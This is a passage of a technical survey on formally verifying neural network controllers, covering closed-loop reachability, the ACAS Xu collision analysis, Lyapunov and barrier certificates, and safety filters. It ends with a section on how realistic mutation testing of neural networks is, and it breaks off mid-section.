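The main objection to conformal guarantees is that the exceptions may be the inputs that matter. If counterexamples make up a millionth of the input set, 1,000 random samples will miss them all 99.9% of the time, but an attacker can search for them. Showing with 99.9% confidence that violations are rarer than one in a million takes about 6.9 million samples with no violations. Reporting a property as "proved" based on a conformal box would therefore be unsound.

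This objection has little force against randomised smoothing, because the certifier generates the noise and needs no assumption about future inputs. The certifier can also make the risk of a false certificate very small. When all the noisy copies agree, doubling their number cuts the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million without reducing the radius. The drawbacks of smoothing are practical, since it lowers accuracy and requires many runs of the network for each prediction.

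Guarantees about single inputs are also harder to apply to learned controllers, which make many decisions in a row. If each decision independently had a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that 100 in a row were all safe would be about 37%. The decisions are not independent, however, and one poor action can lead to states that the calibration set hardly covered. Sampling whole runs of the closed loop avoids the need to combine per-decision probabilities, but the resulting guarantee applies only to runs that start and unfold under the sampled conditions.

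## Proving what a controller does over time, 2018 to 2026

A verifier can prove that a controller's output stays within certain limits for every state in a given set. But each action changes the state, and the next state may lie outside that set. Take a system whose state is a single number x and whose physics is x′ = x + u, where u is the controller's action and x′ is the next state. Suppose a verifier has proved that u lies between −1 and −0.5 whenever x lies between 1 and 2. Two very different controllers satisfy this property:

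- With u = −0.5x, the state halves at every step and settles towards 0.
- With u = 0.5x − 1.5, a state that starts at 1 moves to 0, then −1.5, then −3.75, and continues to run away.

To tell them apart in this respect, a verifier has to analyse the whole closed loop.

### Reachable sets

The reachable set at step t contains every state the closed loop can be in at that step, given a set R₀ of starting states. If f is the controller and g the physics, then

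Rₜ₊₁ = {g(x, f(x)) : x in Rₜ}

Computing these sets exactly is generally intractable when the physics is nonlinear and the controller is a neural network, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains. Verification tools therefore compute larger sets that are guaranteed to contain the true ones:

1. Start with the set of initial states.
2. Enclose all the actions the controller can choose for states in the current set.
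3. Push the states and actions through the physics to enclose all possible next states.
4. Check whether the new set overlaps the unsafe states. If it does not, return to step 2, until the time limit is reached.

If no set overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe up to the time limit. An overlap is inconclusive, because the true reachable set may be smaller than the set enclosing it. The tool can then split the initial set into pieces and try again on each. If the specification also requires the system to reach a goal, the enclosing set must end up entirely inside the goal region.

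### How a small error grows

The controller u = −0.5x shows what can go wrong in step 3. If x lies between 1 and 2, then u lies between −1 and −0.5. Adding the two intervals as if x and u were independent gives a next state between 0 and 1.5. The value 0 would require x = 1 and u = −1, but the controller only chooses −1 when x = 2. The error feeds into the next step:

| Step | Independent intervals | True range |
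|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.75 to 1.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −1.5 to 1.875 | 0.125 to 0.25 |

The computed range grows by half at every step, while the true range halves. After ten steps, the computed range is about 58 wide and the true one about 0.001. If negative states were unsafe, the proof would fail at step 2, although the real system never reaches a negative state. The bounds on u were exact throughout, so a better bound on the network's output would not have helped.

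### Keeping the dependence

Recording how the action depends on the state fixes this. A zonotope represents the state as x = 1.5 + 0.5e, where e ranges from −1 to 1, so u = −0.75 − 0.25e. Adding them gives x′ = 0.75 + 0.25e, which has the exact range, 0.5 to 1. The next step gives 0.375 + 0.125e, which is also exact.

Real controllers are not linear, so some error remains. A Taylor model represents a quantity as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval that covers the error. Suppose a network's output is only known to be within 0.05 of −0.5x. Then

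x₁ = 0.5x₀ + [−0.05, 0.05]
x₂ = 0.25x₀ + [−0.075, 0.075]

The second error is the new 0.05 plus half of the old one. The error stays below 0.1 however many steps follow, because this closed loop halves the old error at each step before adding another 0.05. In a system that amplifies small differences, the error would grow even with the dependence recorded.

*Verisig* (Ivanov and Weimer, 2018), one of the first tools for such proofs, represents a network with differential equations, like those that describe the physical system. It handles networks with the sigmoid activation σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve. For a given input z, the function h(s) = σ(sz) starts at ½ when s = 0, follows the differential equation dh/ds = z·h·(1 − h), and reaches σ(z) when s = 1. A tool for differential equations can therefore compute the network and the physics together. But each neuron adds a variable,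 which makes the combined system very large. Verisig 2.0 instead passes Taylor models directly through the network.

NNV can use exact star sets, but in a closed loop their number can grow rapidly with each control step. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues note in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) that early tools had to merge the sets into a single convex shape or box, which often lost much precision.

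Their own method, now part of CORA, extends zonotopes with powers and products of the shared terms, such as e₁² or e₁e₂. These polynomial zonotopes can be curved, as true reachable sets usually are. The method approximates each activation function with a quadratic. For a ReLU whose input z lies between −2 and 2, the quadratic is (z + 2)²/8, and the true output is at most ½ below it. An ordinary zonotope needs a band of height 1 for the same neuron. However, the description of the set grows with every layer, so it has to be simplified repeatedly in deep networks.

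Other tools use different methods for the network and the physics. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the physics. CROWN-Reach uses CROWN to bound the action by linear functions of the state, then inserts those bounds into Taylor models of the physics. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses a similar combination on the grounds that linear Taylor models become too loose inside a network and higher-order ones need too much computation, whereas CROWN often gives much tighter bounds with moderate extra computation.

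In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) treat all the time steps as one large calculation. They enclose the nonlinear physics between linear bounds, so that the physics and every copy of the controller form a single graph. Branch and bound can then split either a neuron or the range of a state variable at some time step. They still call scalability the central obstacle, because current tools cannot handle the network sizes and nonlinear physics of many real autonomous systems.

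### ACAS Xu in closed loop

The 2017 proofs about the ACAS Xu networks concerned single advisories. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed the closed loop with all 45 prototype networks to find out whether following the advisories prevents collisions. The analysis assumed easy conditions for the system, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory immediately, turning at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. An encounter counts as unsafe if the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

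Bak and Tran changed the system slightly by rounding the state to a grid before the network reads it. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, so running it on each one replaces a proof about its weights. They also worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all the unsafe states into small pieces.
2. For each piece, compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
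3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and discard any where the advice would have been different.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which proves the piece unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range.

A path that can be traced back to a starting state leads to a collision in the rounded system. Bak and Tran then replayed that path without rounding. If the original system avoided the collision, they made the grid finer and searched again.

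The first grid had 1,267,200 pieces, and the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. The aircraft also collided in replays that used the original networks. In one case, a fast intruder approached from behind while the slower aircraft was already moving out of its path, and the system turned the slower aircraft back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the network's input a likely cause.

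Random simulation would have missed most of what the backward search found. Bak and Tran, using their own assumptions, ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, the same number per batch as the developers had used. The batches averaged 17 collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude and 0.07 when their vertical separation was changing. In the changing-altitude simulations, no collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

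The method can also prove safety. With the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the method ruled out every collision in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. The proof applies to the rounded system, checked once per second, not to the original networks. Bak and Tran suggest that a certified aircraft could use the rounding in flight, which would make the proof apply to the system in service, usually with a small loss of performance. Such a system would behave like a large lookup table, which the networks were meant to replace, but would not need to store one.

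### A generated camera

ACAS Xu takes a few numbers as input. If a controller takes camera images instead, step 2 of the procedure has no clear starting point, because no formula describes which images the camera could record in a given state. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a neural network that generates images.

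Katz, Corso and colleagues studied a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network reads an 8-by-16 grey image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's sideways distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. The steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ. They used 10,000 images from a flight simulator to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from the training images. The generator produces an image from p, θ and two extra numbers, which account for variation that p and θ do not determine, such as how much of a painted dash is visible. Connecting the generator to the controller yields one network with four inputs instead of the image's 128 pixels.

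They divided the states into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle for each, and traced which cells could lead to which others. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the computed reachable set shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre and stays there. The proof did not cover some states near the edge where the aircraft points outwards.

The proof assumes that the generator can produce every image the camera will deliver. An unusual shadow or a wet runway may break this assumption, and then the proof no longer applies. To test the assumption, Katz, Corso and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image the generator could produce to each training image. Most were close, but few if any were exact. This test measures how well the generator covers the training images, but it cannot reveal what those images lack. They all came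 from a simulator and showed the same 200 metres of runway.

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) kept the generator but reduced two errors in the reachability analysis. The earlier method had treated the state and the steering angle as independent, as in the interval example, and had rounded the reachable set outwards to whole cells after every control step. Analysing the network and the physics together reduced the final region from 661 cells to 383. Joining two control steps into one calculation, so that rounding happened half as often, reduced it to 240.

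Rounding was a bigger problem in their second system, a car that must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle. Each cell covered 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. When they rounded after every step, Cai and colleagues could not prove a single cell safe, even for an almost stationary car 60 metres away. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in a control step of 0.05 seconds, but that may take it into the next cell, and the method then treats every point in that cell as reachable. After about five seconds of repeated rounding, the computed set reaches the obstacle. When they computed three steps at a time before rounding, they proved 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 cells, and 3,868 remained unresolved. Halving the control rate reduced the unresolved share to 7.4%, although the car braked slightly less well.

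*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) resolved every cell of this benchmark, proving 6,536 cells safe and finding collisions from the other 3,464, using 1,043 GPU-hours. Reasoning backwards from the collision settled more than half of the safe cells. Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe with any controller, because a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop even with full braking.

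But the generator in this benchmark imitated the camera poorly. Its images scored 0.449 for structural similarity to the driving simulator's images, where identical images score 1. For a colour version of the task, Akinwande and colleagues trained a different generator that scored 0.823. Its extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions instead of a range of numbers with no clear meaning. In 550 GPU-hours, they resolved over 80% of the cells, and nearly all of the rest were still unanalysed. They also had to replace the controller's attention-based vision network with a convolutional one, which is easier to bound. The link between the generator and a real camera is still unproven and rests on measured similarity.

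### The 2026 competition

Since 2019, an annual competition called ARCH-COMP has had a category for neural network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe its eighth edition, in which CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. immrax, the newest of the four, mainly combines CROWN's bounds with interval methods for the physics. These are the results on a selection of the problems, with the time taken for each proof:

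| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance for 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Single pendulum: stay within an angle range | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | refuted | 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | 67 s | – | 825 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | – | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
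| Quadrotor: climb to a set height and stay there | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | unknown |
| Cart-pole: balance a pole on a cart | smaller set only, 227 s | unknown | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking: respect a speed limit for 40 s | unknown | – | – | unknown |

Three tools showed that an aeroplane controller violated its specification, and three did so for a second double-pendulum controller. For a system that tells pilots to climb or descend, the tools proved safety for some initial descent rates and found near-collisions for others.

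The two navigation controllers are evidence that training for provability also helps in closed loop. Both have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but one was trained on whole sets of states instead of individual points. CORA proved the property about 180 times faster for that controller than for the other.

The pendulum result depends on how the system is modeled. The other three tools model the controller as choosing an action at fixed intervals and holding it in between, whereas immrax models the action as changing continuously. Under immrax's model, the same network really does violate the specification. This difference may also explain a disagreement about a controller for the orientation of a rotating body, but the report is inconsistent about that result. Its table lists immrax's result as a refutation, while its text describes the system as verified by immrax.

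No tool fully solved the last two problems in the table. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA succeeded only with an initial set 40% as wide in each of four dimensions, or less than 3% of the original volume. The docking problem has simple physics, but the speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach completed the proof only with the range of initial velocities cut in half.

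These networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and progress on them has slowed. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) found that the 2024 results improved on the previous year's and that some tools became up to ten times faster. In 2026, the four returning tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, and the main change was a faster JuliaReach.

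### When the time limit can be dropped

The competition's specifications all cover at most 40 seconds. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes closed-loop verifiers as fundamentally limited to finite times, because their errors compound from step to step. The taxiing aircraft is an exception because the computed set eventually stops changing. The same argument then applies to every later step, so the aircraft stays near the centre as long as the model is accurate.

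The example plant shows the same effect in one step. With u = −0.5x, every state between 0 and 2 moves to a state between 0 and 1, so the state can never leave the original range. Treating x and u as independent would give a range from −1 to 2, and the proof would fail because that range extends below 0. For larger systems, computing reachable sets until they settle is often impractical, so researchers who need guarantees for all time usually look for a certificate function instead.

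## Certificates of stability and safety for learned controllers, 2019 to 2026

A certificate function assigns a number to every state. If a verifier proves that no single step from any state in a region can move this number in the wrong direction, the same proof covers every later step, so the guarantee holds for unlimited time. This avoids the errors that build up over time when computing reachable sets. The difficulty is finding a suitable function, and researchers now often train one alongside the controller.

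### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V acts like a measure of the energy left in the system. If the target state is 0, V has to meet two conditions:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state x.
- V(x′) < V(x) for every state x other than 0, where x′ is the next state.

For the plant x′ = x + u with the controller u = −0.5x, one candidate certificate is V = x². The next state is 0.5x, so V falls to 0.25x², a quarter of its value, at every step, and the state therefore approaches 0 from any start. With the runaway controller u = 0.5x − 1.5, the state 0 leads to −1.5 and V rises from 0 to 2.25, so the check fails. In general, a failed check does not prove instability, because a different V might work.

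Most controllers can stabilise a system only from some starting states. If the plant is x′ = 2x + u and the motor limits u to between −1 and 1, the strongest correction at x = 1 leaves the state at 1, and any larger state grows. The proof therefore covers a region of attraction, a set of states from which the system is sure to reach the target. Researchers usually describe it as all states with V(x) < ρ, for some number ρ. If V falls at every step that starts in this set, the state cannot leave, because V would have to rise.

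Engineers traditionally built the Lyapunov function V by hand from the system's physics, or searched for a polynomial one. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) points out that some very simple stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function, which is one reason to use neural networks.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function B proves safety instead of stability. It separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, and the system cannot cross it:

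- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0.

Suppose the state of the loop with u = −0.5x starts between 1 and 2, and negative states are unsafe. The function B(x) = x(x − 2) is zero or less exactly when x lies between 0 and 2. The state never leaves this range, so B never becomes positive. This proves that the loop is always safe, but not that the state approaches 0. With u = 0, the state would never move, and B would still meet all three conditions.

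*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) puts both kinds of function into one scheme. For each requirement, a proof rule lists conditions, and any function that meets them proves that the system satisfies the requirement.

### Training against a verifier

Chang, Roohi and Gao first presented their method in 2019. It trains the controller and V together. Their systems change continuously, so V̇, the rate at which V changes over time, replaces the difference between two steps. The method works as follows:

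1. On a set of sample states, adjust the controller and V to reduce the average of max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x)), plus V(0)². Each term is positive only where a condition fails.
2. Search the whole region for a state with V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the samples and return to step 1.
4. If the search proves that there is none, stop.

The solver dReal searches for states that violate a condition. It allows a small numerical tolerance, so it may return a state that only nearly violates one. This is harmless because the state just becomes another training sample. When dReal finds no violation, that result is reliable.

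The search leaves out a small ball around the target, because V and its rate of change are zero at the target and too small nearby for numerical methods to handle. In the example with V = x², V falls by 0.75x² per step, which is less than a millionth at x = 0.001. A verifier whose bounds are off by a millionth cannot prove that V falls there. Because the ball is excluded, the proof shows only that the state comes very close to the target. Chang and colleagues argue that deviations this small are physically insignificant.

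Chang and colleagues proved much larger regions of attraction than linear or polynomial methods had on tasks such as landing a drone and balancing a jointed robot. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) built the same kind of loop into a general tool that also produces barrier functions and handles discrete-time systems. But solvers of this kind slow down quickly as the formulas grow. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) report in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* that Chang and colleagues' method struggled beyond two state dimensions.

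### The final check as a network query

Yang, Dai and colleagues used the network verifier α,β-CROWN instead, which meant turning the conditions into a property of a single network. They chose a box of states and required the following for every x in it:

V(x) ≥ ρ, or else V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ lies in the box

The first option exempts states outside the region of attraction. The constant κ sets how fast V has to fall, and V = x² in the example allows any κ up to 0.75. Since x′ = g(x, f(x)), one network can contain the controller f, the physics g and two copies of V. A final layer combines the conditions into one number, which must never be positive:

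min(ρ − V(x), max(0, V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + d(x′)) ≤ 0

Here d(x′) measures how far x′ lies outside the box. The result is an ordinary verification query. Because these systems have few state variables, branch and bound splits the box of states rather than the neurons. It splits most finely near the target, where the margins are smallest.

Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box, then certified only the largest region V(x) < ρ that fitted inside. Yang and colleagues give an example with two state variables, a square box and V = x₁² + x₂². The earlier rule certifies a circle that fills 79% of the square, while their rule certifies the whole square. For a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moving in a vertical plane, no proof was possible under the earlier rule, because an attack always found a state in the box where V did not fall fast enough.

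They also proved stability for controllers that cannot read the full state and rely on an extra network, the observer, to estimate it. One controller balances a pendulum using only its angle, and another keeps the quadrotor at a constant height using six distance readings from a laser sensor. The proof must also cover every possible estimation error, which doubles the number of dimensions.

### From two dimensions to eight

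Yang and colleagues trained on individual states where an attack found a violation, and ran the verifier only at the end. As with image classifiers, this can leave the network hard to verify. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied certified training, developed earlier for images. The method, CT-BaB, divides the box into smaller boxes, trains on the verifier's bound for each, and splits those it cannot yet verify. For the quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million during 1.5 hours of training. The loss also needs a term that favours a large region of attraction, because training could otherwise meet the conditions trivially by raising V above ρ almost everywhere.

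For each of the two methods, the table gives the verification time, then the volume of the proved region. The volumes mix units such as metres and radians, so they can be compared only within a row. The last column gives the share of the box that CT-BaB's region fills.

| System | Dimensions | Training on violations | CT-BaB | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s, 239 | 1.8 s, 505 | 88% |
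| Vehicle following a path, wide steering limit | 2 | 39 s, 18.3 | 3.0 s, 20.8 | 58% |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s, 6.3 | 5.3 s, 12.2 | 52% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 2.7 s, 1.35 | 8% |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | – | 16 s, 47 | 0.9% |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h, 3.3 | 49 s, 54 | 1.0% |
| Quadrotor, laser sensor only | 8 | 8.9 h, 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |

CT-BaB's times depend on starting the final verification from the boxes that training has already split. When the verifier started from the undivided box, it did not finish the proof for the last system in 12 hours.

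The shares fall partly because of geometry. A region half as wide as the box in every direction fills a quarter of it in two dimensions, but only 0.4% in eight. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) notes that random training samples almost always miss a region of attraction that fills so little of the box. Its method chooses samples by gradient search and enlarges the training region as the controller improves.

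Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like its predecessors, has worked only on low-dimensional systems. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) identifies a theoretical obstacle as well, proving that verifying a piecewise linear Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. Its tool lists the linear regions of a ReLU network in parallel and checks the Lyapunov conditions in each, using the exact dynamics instead of a piecewise linear approximation. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for barrier functions and reports its clearest gains on high-dimensional systems.

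### Two competition benchmarks

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, has two benchmarks of this kind, one of which is LSNC. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes the original version of LSNC, which used the quadrotor's nonlinear equations. The 2026 version replaces the equations with a small ReLU network that approximates them. Each of its 80 problems covers a ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, which leaves out the area around the target.

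The combined network has six inputs and only 275 parameters, but according to Ladner and colleagues, only α,β-CROWN and a new tool called Vibecheck proved any of the properties. Each proved 68 and refuted the other 12.

The second benchmark, cersyve, draws on nine control tasks with two to six state variables. The tools check whether every state the certificate accepts meets the safety constraint, and whether the system always stays within the accepted set. In 2026, three tools solved all 12 scored problems, and the properties held in half of them. α,β-CROWN took about one to three seconds per proof.

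### Overriding unsafe actions

Engineers can also run a controller they haven't proved safe and block its unsafe actions. A filter based on a barrier function B allows any action whose next state x′ satisfies B(x′) ≤ 0, and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that does. In the example, B(x) = x(x − 2) requires x + u to lie between 0 and 2. At state 0, the runaway controller u = 0.5x − 1.5 proposes −1.5, and the filter changes this to 0. Engineers call a barrier function used this way a control barrier function. A shield does the same for a model with finitely many states and actions, typically by looking up the allowed actions in a table.

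With a filter, the safety proof no longer depends on the controller's weights, so engineers can retrain the controller or use one that is too large to verify. But they have to prove that the filter always has an allowed action. For example, a car's filter cannot only require a positive distance to the obstacle, because a fast car may already be too close to stop. The barrier has to exclude those states too.

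If the barrier is a neural network, this proof involves the barrier, the physics and the range of available actions together. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) encloses the whole problem between linear bounds, and its method handles much larger networks than tools based on general solvers.

A learned barrier without a complete proof can fail. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) tested one on a quadrotor among obstacles, and 5 of 576 runs ended in a collision. Adding a check at each time step and an emergency brake prevented all the collisions. These fallbacks acted in 2% to 13% of the steps and were not certified, so the collision-free runs do not prove that the system is safe.

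### The model and the real plant

All these proofs concern a model of the physics, which is the obvious objection to them. Shi and colleagues assume that the equations are known, and the 2026 LSNC proofs are about a network that only approximates a quadrotor. One of the cersyve tasks in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024), a robot dog, is further removed from the physics because a single fitted network represents both the robot and its controller.

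One approach is to prove the property for every plant close to the model. Suppose the real next state is x + u + w, where w is a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. With u = −0.5x, V = x² still falls whenever x is more than 0.2 from the target, so the state settles within about 0.2 of it. But the barrier proof fails, because a disturbance can push the system from state 0 to −0.1, which is unsafe. The proof would work if only states below −0.2 were unsafe, because the system cannot leave the range from −0.2 to 2.

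The limit on w also needs evidence. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) learns the physics from samples and tightens the Lyapunov conditions to cover the learned model's error, so that the result also holds for the real system. This requires a limit on how sharply the real physics can change between samples. Yang and colleagues note that the method handled only two-dimensional systems. If the uncertainty is in the values of known plant parameters, training can cover a range of those values, as in *Neural-NPV Control* (2026).

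Another approach is to correct the model during operation. *Neural Barriers* (2026) describes flight experiments with a 38-gram drone whose safety filter enforces a minimum distance of one metre from the centre of each obstacle. A network learns the model's error from about the last minute of flight. The experiments rely on a motion-capture system, which few drones have outside a laboratory, to measure the drone's position 120 times a second.

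A monitor can also check the assumptions behind a proof while the system runs. If the model predicts a state of 0.5 and the sensors read 0.65, the disturbance was larger than the assumed maximum of 0.1, and the proof no longer applies. The system can then switch to a simpler backup controller. But the monitor detects a broken assumption only after the state has changed, so the backup controller needs its own proof, covering the states where it may have to take over. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) moves checking of the certificate itself to run time.

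## Whether the mutants are realistic and affordable, 2020 to 2026

By 2021, testers could make thousands of mutants of a neural network and use statistics to decide which ones a test set killed. But it was still unclear whether the mutants behaved like real faults, and making them by retraining took days of computing even for a small network.

### No competent programmer

In 2021, Annibale Panichella and Cynthia Liem argued that the two hypotheses behind mutation testing do not simply carry over to neural networks. One of them, the competent programmer hypothesis, is about mistakes people make, but a training algorithm sets a network's weights. Neither programmers nor training algorithms mistakenly swap two neurons, so a mutant made that way does not represent a real mistake.

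People write the training code and collect the data, and they make mistakes in both. A small mistake, such as one wrong digit in the learning rate, can change every weight in the trained network. It is then unclear which faults are simple, which makes the coupling effect hard to apply, since it claims that tests that expose simple faults also expose complex ones.

Panichella and Liem compared training to test-driven development, in which a programmer keeps changing the code until it passes the tests. The training algorithm corresponds to the programmer and the labelled examples to the tests, so an operator that corrupts the training labels changes the tests, not the program.

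Their argument shows only that the hypotheses could fail for networks. DeepCrime, which inserts faults before training, partly answers it by copying mistakes that developers have made. But a mutant can have the same form as a real mistake and still misclassify quite different inputs, so answering the question required an experiment.

### Mutants against 86 real faults

Ahmed and colleagues carried out this experiment in 2025. Suitable faults are scarce. An earlier attempt to reproduce faults reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow succeeded for only about 3% of them. The team kept 86 of the 221 faults in four public collections. These 86 affect classifiers, do not crash the program and run in one common software environment. Nineteen are flaws in the training data, such as missing values, outliers and duplicates. The other 67 are mistakes in the training code, most often in the activation functions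 or in settings such as the learning rate.

For each fault, they treated the repaired version as the original and mutated it with two tools. DeepCrime produced the pre-training mutants, a median of 153 per fault. DeepMutation++, which alters trained networks directly, produced the post-training mutants. It was run once with its default settings (a median of 30 mutants) and once with increasingly drastic settings (a median of 16).

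They trained the original, the faulty version and each pre-training mutant five times. As in the DeepCrime evaluation, each test input t then has a killing probability K(t), the share of the pairs in which only the original is right. Two measures then compare a mutant M with the real fault F, with sums over all test inputs:

coupling strength = Σ min(K_M(t), K_F(t)) / Σ K_M(t)

overlap = Σ min(K_M(t), K_F(t)) / Σ max(K_M(t), K_F(t))

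Suppose three test inputs have killing probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 for the mutant, and 1, 0 and 0.6 for the fault. The minima add up to 0.8, the mutant's probabilities to 1 and the maxima to 1.8. The coupling strength is 0.8/1 = 0.8, because the input that most often exposes the mutant always exposes the fault. The overlap is only 0.8/1.8 ≈ 0.44, mainly because the third input often exposes the fault but never the mutant.

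The table counts the faults for which pre-training mutants had the highest median on each measure.

| Collection | Faults | Highest coupling | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML (data faults) | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| DeepFD | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| DeepLocalize | 18 | 8 | 13 |
| defect4ML | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| All | 86 | 56 | 64 |

Ahmed and colleagues counted every tie as a win for the pre-training mutants because these more often include a few with very high coupling. This inflates the counts. For seven faults, both measures were close to zero, mostly because the original and nearly all its mutants classified the test inputs perfectly. Ties at zero also counted as wins for pre-training. Even without those seven faults, pre-training mutants would lead for at least 49 of the remaining 79 on coupling and 57 on overlap. The statistical tests, which compare the medians directly and do not depend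 on the tie rule, also favour pre-training mutants on both measures (p < 0.001).

The advantage was spread across many operators. Most of the 18 pre-training operators in the ranking had a median coupling above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6. The best post-training operator, which blocks neurons, reached about 0.5, and the post-training operators that add, remove or duplicate whole layers ranked last.

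However, a high coupling strength is easy to achieve. If a fault made the network misclassify every input, every killable mutant would have a perfect coupling of 1. Very mild mutants also tend to score well, because the few inputs that expose them are probably borderline cases that almost any fault would cause the network to misclassify. This may explain why the operator that removes the validation data is among the three best for coupling but only average for overlap. That operator never produced a killable mutant in the original evaluation of DeepCrime.

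Overlap is a stricter measure, and its medians are low, at about 0.15 to 0.25 for pre-training operators and below 0.2 for post-training ones. A typical DeepCrime mutant therefore fails on largely different inputs from the real fault. This is partly because the study compared each fault with mutants of every kind, so a wrong learning rate, for example, was also compared with corrupted labels. The results are good evidence that pre-training mutants are more realistic than those of DeepMutation++, but much weaker evidence that pre-training mutants can replace real faults in experiments.

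The mutants resembled data faults less than they resembled code faults. Overlap stayed below 0.4 for all 19 data faults, and near-perfect coupling was much rarer than with code faults. DeepCrime can delete, relabel or add noise to training examples, but it has no operator for missing values or plain duplicates. The data faults also had no definitive repaired version, so Ahmed and colleagues tried every relevant cleaning method and used whichever gave the best network.

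### From realistic mutants to useful scores

Testers want to know whether a test set with a higher mutation score finds more faults. For each network, TEASMA, a method that Abbasishahkoo and colleagues published in 2024, uses the training data to fit a curve relating the mutation score to the share of faults detected, then predicts that share for a new test set. With post-training mutants, the predictions agreed closely with the actual shares.

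But TEASMA defines a "fault" as a group of similar misclassified inputs, not a mistake in the code or data. The result therefore supports using the mutation score to judge whether a test set covers the different ways a network goes wrong. It does not show that the mutants resemble developers' mistakes, though the score may be useful even if they don't.

### Faster mutants that are harder to kill

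Pre-training mutants are slow to produce because each one has to be trained several times. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed and Makedonski, 2026) cites an experiment in which DeepCrime needed more than 123 hours for one small digit classifier. DeepMutation++ was about 150 times faster on the same task. Running the mutants can also take a long time. In another experiment, testing nearly 5,000 mutants of three networks on 10,000 inputs each took about three weeks on a powerful server.

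Kim and colleagues tried to improve post-training mutants so that testers would not need mutants that require retraining. Their tool, MuFF, has two operators. The weight inhibitor multiplies randomly chosen weights (5% of them in the experiments) by 1 − λ, with λ between 0 and 1. The neuron inhibitor does the same to the outgoing weights of randomly chosen neurons. With λ = 0.3, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.35.

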